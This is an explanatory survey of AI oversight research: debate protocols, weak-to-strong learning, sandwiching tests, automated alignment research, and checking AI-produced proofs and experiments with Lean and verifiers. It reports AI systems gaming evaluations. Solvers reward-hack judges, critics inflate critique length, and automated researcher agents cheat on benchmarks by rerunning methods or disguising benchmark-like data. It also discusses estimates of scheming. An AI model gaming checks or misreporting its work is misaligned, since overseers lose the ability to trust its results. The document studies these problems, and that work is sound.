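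In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *prover-estimator debate*, Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a claim where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims 99.9%, which means he expects one to be false. If Alice bets that a random claim is true, at odds that match his figure, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. If she can't find the factor either, she can't show that Bob's figures are wrong, and he wins.

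Now suppose the number is prime, and an honest Alice makes the same 1,000 claims. They are all true, but Bob can still assign each one a probability of 99.9%. The prime and non-prime cases differ by only a tenth of a percentage point on each claim, so the judge can't tell this debate from the dishonest one. The protocol therefore rejects her argument. To win, she needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts.

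Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- An honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable parts can win against any estimator.
- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, without using much more computing power than the prover.

So instability may lead the judge to reject a true claim, but it doesn't help a debater defend a false one. This answers the obfuscated arguments problem, though the judge may reject many true claims if AI systems can't find stable arguments for them. The proof also relies on correct human answers to the narrow questions at the end, and on training that leads both systems to debate well. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability, so this part of the case for debate needed human checking too.

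### How debate has worked in experiments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on people who were not experts in the topics. They collected 507 human judgements in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements and answered the person's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

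Debate helped people give up false beliefs, but their accuracy of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly a hundred judgements per experiment, the margin of error is about ten points. Weighted group votes did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance.

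Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which an AI judge benefits. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers then added a critic, a copy of the stronger model that could agree or disagree with the solution. They scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to performance on correct and on incorrect solutions:

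| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three critic-judge pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge mostly summarised the critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because an objection such as "this program fails on an empty list" helps a judge who tries an empty list. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single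 critique.

Both experiments used debate to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model on mathematics problems. A Gemini model wrote a solution, another copy criticised it, and a smaller Gemini model voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

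Without a critic, the solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the lasting reliability than on the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. However, they also used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep the training stable. Slower training might itself delay the decline, though it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

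The result also depended on a 150-word limit for each critique. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit may keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

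### Learning from a weaker teacher

Decomposition and debate try to improve people's verdicts on difficult work. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* starts from verdicts that people can already give and relies on the model to extend them correctly. In 2023 Collin Burns and other researchers tested this with a weaker model in place of the people. It labelled examples, and a stronger model trained on its labels. Success is usually measured by the share of the gap that the student closes:

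(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 80%, and the same student would score 90% if trained on true labels, the student has closed 20 points of the 30-point gap, or two thirds.

A student model can do better than its teacher because it may already be able to do the task and need the labels only to identify which task to do. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the correct pattern is usually still the easiest one to learn. But if the teacher always overlooks the same kind of bug, the student learns from the labels that such bugs are acceptable.

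People either verify only the work they are able to check or give verdicts they know are imperfect. They then have to assume that the model learned "give the correct answer" and not "give the answer the teacher would accept". Carlsmith suggests testing this assumption in steps. If people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Good results would be some evidence about level 3. But both lessons lead to the same answers as long as people can check reliably, so they may first lead to different answers at level 3, where nobody can see the difference.

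### Testing oversight where someone knows the answers

Testing these methods requires both people who can't judge the work and people who can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called *sandwiching*, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues set out more formally in 2022. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model to answer questions in the experts' field, without the experts' help, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts'. For example, people without medical training might use a chatbot to diagnose patients from written case histories, and doctors would mark the diagnoses afterwards.

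This test can show that a method fails. If people trust the chatbot's wrong diagnoses even after a debate, the method isn't ready for harder work. Success is more difficult to interpret. Developers most need oversight on questions whose answers nobody knows, but researchers can run the test only on questions with known answers. Those may be easier to oversee, since people managed to settle them.

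The success of oversight also depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap, but all four games succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. Tests at several gaps are more useful than one good result because they can reveal such a trend. Anyone who extends the trend beyond the tested gaps still has to assume that it continues.

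### Automating alignment research

Alignment research is the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Many researchers hope that AI systems will do much of this work, since AI could do it faster than people. Somebody would then have to judge whether the results are good enough to rely on when developers build the next, more capable system.

Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of success, because people can test a lot of the research. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a chatbot gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers may disagree about what an experiment means but can test their interpretations with further experiments. He worries more about what he calls *conceptual research*, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes overall safety strategies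 and theories about systems that don't exist yet. People have a weak record of settling such questions, as the long disagreements in philosophy show.

Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the checking of the rest. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on debate, on how models extend what they learn from easy tasks to hard ones, and on what a model's internal activity reveals about its aims. These experiments would also help people judge the process behind a piece of work. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent so much detail. A superintelligent suspect could invent it, so the detective has to consider who is giving the alibi as well as its content.

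Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that mostly testable work would be enough to build an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers. That system could then help with the conceptual questions. Someone still has to combine the experimental results into an argument that a system is safe, and he accepts that this is partly a conceptual task.

### Why iteration may not be enough

Four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute focus on that final argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They imagine a series of AI systems, each of which helps estimate the probability that the next one is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. They argue that these estimates could be badly wrong even if none of the systems producing them is trying to deceive anyone.

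They distinguish *crisp tasks*, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy tasks*, where even experts may disagree about what counts as success. Writing code for an experiment is usually crisp, while deciding what its result implies about a future system is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which people make systematic mistakes.

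Their argument has three main parts:

1. **Nobody can safely observe the real outcome.** Developers can't put a powerful system in a position to cause a disaster and see whether it does. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and someone must judge how much these say about the real system.
2. **The evidence shares its errors.** Automated researchers may have the same training and rely on the same assumptions, so their studies can all be wrong together.
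3. **Iteration may come too late.** Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to drop the idea. Their mistake did no great harm in the meantime. An overconfident safety estimate could put a dangerous system into use before anyone notices the error.

The second point can make a large difference. Suppose the odds that a new system is scheming are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Ten studies then give reassuring results, and each result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 4 × 2¹⁰, or 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%. If all ten depend on a single assumption and would succeed or fail together, they count as one study, and the odds fall only to 1 to 8, or about 11%. Treating them as independent would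 then understate the probability of scheming by a factor of more than 400, even if each study reported its own result correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training AI systems to win reviewers' approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a researcher agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which allows the model under test to detect the test's purpose.

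They doubt that existing oversight methods solve this. Splitting a task into parts may still leave fuzzy questions, such as how relevant one experiment is. Debate breaks a claim into a chain of logical steps, but a safety estimate has to combine many uncertain results whose errors are correlated. Generalisation from easier tasks is hard to confirm because nobody can measure performance on the task that matters.

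Bowkis and colleagues' argument about iteration is strongest for failures that appear only once a system is powerful enough to do serious damage. It is weaker for problems such as flattery, which users encounter every day and developers can measure. Developers can correct many errors by experimenting on weaker models, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that developers can test alignment methods on them.

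### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a test of AI systems on alignment problems that people can already measure. The researchers, working in a research programme at Anthropic, chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and shared the results.

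Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On every benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving results on only the easiest benchmark.

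The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each failure stayed completely hidden from them. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they improved results on almost every failure when another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. This is good evidence that the agents had done more than learn the quirks of particular tests. When they worked towards only a single benchmark, however, their methods didn't carry over.

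For comparison, 28 people who had published on at least one of the failures contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours, and the researchers implemented their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. But the people couldn't see any results and use them to improve their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison between people and AI systems.

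The researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. Some agents tried to disguise training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the final methods came from a detected cheating attempt. The 2.4% doesn't include any cheating that the monitor missed.

These results support the first stage of Carlsmith's plan for problems with a good measure of success. They don't show that the measures were right, because people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks before the agents started. A separate check for lost abilities shows why these choices matter. The best methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but they passed because the check could reliably detect only larger drops. An AI judged the conversations,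 so the scores weren't observations of harm or honesty in real use. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they say their results may not apply to the fuzzy research that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

### What would decide between the two views

Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. propose similar experiments, in which people from outside a field try to reach the right conclusion about a piece of research with a model's help. The research would have been finished after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have seen the result. Carlsmith suggests testing physicists who don't know string theory on recent string theory results. Researchers could also plant mistakes in a collection of papers and ask reviewers to find them with AI assistance.

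A fair test of Carlsmith's hope would need tasks that include the judgement and the correlated errors that make safety estimates hard. Reviewers might read twenty studies, several of which share a hidden flaw, and estimate the probability that the studies' common conclusion is true. Over many such collections, about nine in ten of the conclusions they rate 90% likely should turn out to be true. Carlsmith's view would gain support if AI assistance brought non-experts close to the experts' accuracy, and if this continued as the tasks became fuzzier and the models stronger. Bowkis and colleagues' view would gain support if reviewers instead grew more confident without becoming more accurate, or treated related studies as independent.

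Even a very good result would not rule out rare failures. A review process that misses 5% of serious errors would catch all 60 planted ones about one time in twenty. The reviewers would also have practised only on the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant.

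## How far AI-produced mathematics and science can be trusted before testing

A proof checker catches any invalid step in a formal proof, including kinds of mistakes that reviewers might not think to look for. People can therefore trust AI-produced mathematics further than other AI-produced research before an expert has read it. How much further depends on exactly what the checker tested. OpenAI released hundreds of cases in the second half of 2026.

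### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement and a formal proof. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The proof's length, its author, and the author's confidence make no difference. A writer can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add an unproved assumption as an axiom, but Lean can list both, so a reader can quickly rule them out.

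If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the accepted axioms. Lean doesn't check whether the statement means what its writer intended. For counting numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because there are no negative counting numbers. The familiar rule "(a − b) + b = a" is therefore false in Lean for these numbers, since with a = 2 and b = 3 the left side is 0 + 3 = 3. Someone who overlooks this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended. A person who knows the subject has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though this usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

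A valid proof may also be of little interest, or rely on someone else's ideas. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its Astra model in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model also formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI said in its press release that the problems had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. But experts who read the paper in detail told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. The proofs are still valid, but they are weaker evidence of what the model can discover without such ideas.

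### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

Mathematicians usually learn from a written proof, and an AI system can translate one into Lean. People may then assume that Lean has checked the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show with a simple example why this doesn't follow. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

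They wrote a faulty proof in which they factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are never negative. At x = 0 the left side is 1 but this product is −1, so the factorisation is wrong. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean confirmed the theorem, which was true, but the original written proof was still wrong.

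Such substitutions are likely whenever the only test is whether Lean accepts the result. The AI system revises its Lean code until the proof passes, and the test doesn't reward it for staying close to the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can pass the test only by departing from it.

The same problem affects OpenAI's best-known result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, both written out and formalised in Lean. The question is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The model developed the solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned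 about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two versions. One step in the written proof limits how large a certain function N⁻¹F can be, given the size of another function F. Let ‖F‖ᵣ be the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The written proof claims

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

whereas the closest result in the Lean code is

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

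where C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. The Lean version needs control over one more derivative of F, so it is a weaker result. In another step, a bound on the effect of pressure, the Lean code uses a substantially different argument and arrives at a different bound.

These differences do not cast doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves it, and they don't claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who borrows the four-derivative estimate for other work would be relying on a claim that the Lean code Bastounis and colleagues examined doesn't establish.

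Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in written mathematics is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. No program could therefore guarantee a faithful translation of every text, but people can still check a particular translation, as the three researchers did. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) instead tested searching for formal proofs of open problems from the start. This approach avoids the need to trust an informal proof, but people still have to check the formal statement, and someone has to explain the proof if others are to learn from it.

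### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, some to repair proofs or correct claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the sign error, while other outlets credit outside experts.

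About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-produced mathematics manuscripts had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). For these, what remains is mostly to check that the formal statement is the intended one and that the result is new and worth knowing. People still have to find any errors in the other 58%. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that unformalised results may contain errors. When it attempted ten research problems in February, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review."

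Experts will need a long time to review so many manuscripts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean, looked at thirty in his field of number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the unformalised proofs to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

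Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families come from a much larger number of attempts. The failures matter because the model could produce a convincing but false proof for any problem it can't solve. Suppose that it correctly solves 300 problems and produces a convincing false proof for 2% of the rest. If it tried 600 problems, about 6 of its 306 apparent solutions would be false, or 2%. If it tried 4,000 and produced false proofs at the same rate, about 74 of 374 would be false, or 20%. Lean avoids this problem because it rejects false proofs, however many problems the model tries.

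### When nobody understands the proof

On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is the first part of another prize problem. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. They already trust it because its predictions are extremely accurate, but mathematicians want to know that its equations define a consistent theory without approximations.

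OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the claim. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, and the physicists said that they "do not claim to fully understand" it. Instead, they checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Lean can check the roughly one million lines of code, and a few people who understand the problem can check the statement.

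In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the Columbia University blogger Peter Woit, a persistent critic of hype in physics, rejects the claim that the result solves half of the prize problem. He also notes that OpenAI described related material as a completion of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, although it lacks the Higgs field that the Standard Model needs. A proof checker can't settle whether the formal object deserves that name. Woit grants that a Lean-verified proof of something new and important in mathematics shows that a paper contains something worthwhile, but he doesn't extend this to claims in theoretical physics that lack such a proof.

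### Research that a computer can run

Much research in computer science consists of running programs, so an AI system can often test its ideas without a laboratory. For example, it can train a language model with a new method and check whether the model's test score rises. Until someone runs the experiment, even an expert's opinion of the idea is only a prediction.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang measured how much expert ratings of research ideas change once the ideas are carried out. In an earlier study, experts had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. This time, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Ratings for novelty, excitement, effectiveness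 and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost their original advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

An idea can look exciting on paper because its description leaves out what would go wrong. It may need data that nobody has, or a simpler method may work just as well. The random assignment mattered because researchers who chose their own projects might have put more effort into the human ideas. The study used ideas from a 2024 model, so the gap may differ for current models. The final ratings are still opinions, but the reviewers had experimental results to base them on.

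Newer agents can also do much of the execution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but researchers who had worked on the original papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers may have favoured their own approach to questions they had already answered.

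Agents can also test people's published research. Researchers at SAI Labs had agents examine 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The agents extracted the main claims and repeated experiments where they could. According to Inc. Russia, 92 of the papers had at least five claims that the agents could check. The agents reproduced more than 40% of those claims in only 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

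This doesn't mean that most of the claims are false. An agent may fail because the paper leaves out a setting, because the experiment needs more computing power than it has, or because it makes a mistake. Suppose that 90% of claims are true, and that the agent reproduces half of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 83%,

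so the failure has only lowered it from 90%. After a success it is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99%.

A success from such an agent is much stronger evidence than a failure. To measure these rates for a real agent, researchers would have to test it on claims that people had already reproduced or refuted.

If an agent reruns the original code on the original data and gets the same results, it confirms only that the code produces the reported numbers. A mistake in the data or a badly chosen test would affect both runs. To find out whether the method works more widely, the agent needs different data.

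### The A-Lab's new materials

In laboratory science, it can be hard to tell what an experiment has produced, even after it is finished. A 2023 paper in *Nature* by Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. The researchers used large databases of computer simulations to choose 58 target materials they expected to be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, software analysed the products, and the system changed its recipes when they failed. The team reported that the laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days.

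To identify each product, the A-Lab shone X-rays at the powder. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks. Machine-learning models then matched the peaks to possible structures. The X-ray patterns were observations, but identifying the materials also depended on how the software interpreted them.

In 2024, Josh Leeman and colleagues, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One of their main objections was that the simulations left out disorder. They gave each kind of atom its own places in the crystal, but in many real crystals two similar metals share the same places at random. Leeman and colleagues argued that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew. An ordered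 version would often produce a few extra peaks, so a careful reading of the patterns could have distinguished the two. The A-Lab's team defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better.

The dispute shows that an automated experiment can still reach an ungrounded conclusion. The A-Lab took its candidate structures from simulations that assumed the atoms were ordered, then looked for those candidates in the data. If the true structure isn't among the candidates, the software can at best choose a similar but wrong one. Other scientists were able to notice this from the original X-ray patterns, but could not have done so from the software's labels alone.

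### More ideas than experiments

AI systems can now suggest hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Some accounts round the 41% up to "nearly half". The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users.

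Checking also uses up part of the time AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that researchers in some computational fields can complete the whole process on a computer, though they may still lack good data or enough computing power. In the physical sciences, checking a prediction often means doing the experiment the scientist had hoped to avoid. Robots can help, but James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that they are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

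The study didn't assess how good the untested hypotheses were. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering, since scientists chose to keep them. But a backlog would also grow if AI systems supplied plausible ideas that were almost all false, because scientists can't reject such ideas just by reading them. The 41% figure shows that testing hasn't kept up with ideas, but it doesn't measure how many of the untested hypotheses are true.

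A model might help by choosing which hypotheses to test. Suppose that 5% of a laboratory's 400 hypotheses are true and that it can test 40 of them. If it picks at random, it should find two true ones. If 15% of the model's top 40 are true, it should find six. Those tests would show that the top of the ranking is better than average, but not how many true hypotheses the model had put near the bottom. The laboratory should therefore also test a few low-ranked hypotheses, or it may keep rejecting a whole class of true ones without finding out.

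### When a simulation can replace a measurement

The other way to shorten the queue is to simulate some experiments. Engineers and chemists already do this where they know the relevant physical laws, have measured the starting conditions, and can estimate how far off the results will be. They can make that estimate only by comparing simulated results with measurements.

Whether a simulation can replace an experiment depends on the decision as well as on the program. Suppose a chemist has a program that calculates melting points. She compares its results with careful measurements of 100 compounds that nobody used to build it. On average the results are 4 °C too high, and after she corrects for this, about 95% of them fall within 12 °C of the measurement. For a new compound of the same kind, the program gives 146 °C, so she estimates 142 °C, with a range of roughly 130 to 154 °C. This is enough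 to tell her that the compound will stay solid on a shelf in summer. If she wants to confirm the identity of a sample by checking that it melts within 2 °C of the expected temperature, she needs a measurement.

The margin of 12 °C holds only for compounds like those in the comparison. If all 100 were small organic molecules, she can infer little from it about a metal alloy. Comparing the program with another simulation wouldn't help much if both used the same approximations. Testing it on the compounds its developers used to adjust it could make it look more accurate than it is. The A-Lab dispute illustrates a harder problem. A calculation might get the energy of ordered crystals right every time and still not show which real materials will be disordered.

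Measurements can be wrong too, and predictions can help find the errors. Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, used AI to predict boiling points. Some of the predictions disagreed with a reference collection that chemists had used for about 75 years. Pios at first blamed the model, but he checked the original publications and found that the reference values were wrong, Inc. Russia reports. In another case, incorrect measurements from about a century ago had ended up in reference books.

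### What automated error detection can show

Pios's discovery supports a more optimistic view of verification. AI systems can read far more papers than people can, and a person can often confirm a reported error quickly, even when finding it would have taken a long time. Zou and colleagues built a tool that looks for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and numbers, in papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They estimated that the average number of errors per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Some of the errors these tools report may not be real.

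The best evidence that AI verifiers are improving comes from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026). Between January and April 2026, their project used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies, far more than they could afford to have experts check. So they developed CRED, a classification of research errors, and a benchmark that measures the share of such errors an AI verifier finds, called its *recall*. The first reasoning models, eighteen months earlier, had a recall of about 30%. The best models had reached about 83% by February 2026, and a model called Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July. The lowest cost of achieving 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

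The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error, and recall is lower when a paper contains more. The NeurIPS estimate suggests that ordinary papers often contain several. If a verifier had an independent 99% chance of finding each of six errors, it would find all six 94% of the time (0.99⁶), but with an 83% chance for each, it would do so only 33% of the time.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. A verifier that flagged every sentence as an error would have 100% recall but be useless. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that are real, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured it with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, not with the one that reached 99% recall. If a verifier with 99% recall reports 500 errors in a set of papers that contains 100, its precision is only about 20%, and people will have to rule out about 400 false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that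 the verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable to use for deciding which papers could skip human review.

A measurement of recall, like the tests of human oversight, covers only errors that someone already knows about. CRED is also limited to the kinds of error its creators have classified so far, and they don't claim it is complete.

A paper with an error may still have a true conclusion, as with the faulty proof about x³ − x² − x + 1. A paper can also reach a false conclusion without containing an error that a reader could find. Suppose a study finds that employment rose in a town after it cut bus fares, and concludes that the cut caused the rise. The data are genuine, the calculations are correct, and the paper reports every step accurately. But a factory opened nearby in the same month, and neither the paper nor its data includes this. A verifier that only reads the paper can't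 detect the problem, but one that also searches local news might discover the factory.

Chance alone can produce false conclusions. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 papers, each on a different policy, and 100 of the policies have a real effect. The system makes no mistakes. Its statistical test detects 80% of the real effects and reports an effect for 5% of the policies that have none, which is the usual limit for such tests. It will then report 80 real effects and 45 false ones. A perfect verifier would approve all 125 papers, yet 36% of their conclusions would be false.

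Repeating the calculations would give the same 125 results. If researchers collected new data on each policy and applied the same test, about 64 of the 80 real effects would appear again, along with two or three of the 45 false ones. False conclusions would fall from 36% of all the papers to about 3% of those whose results appeared again.
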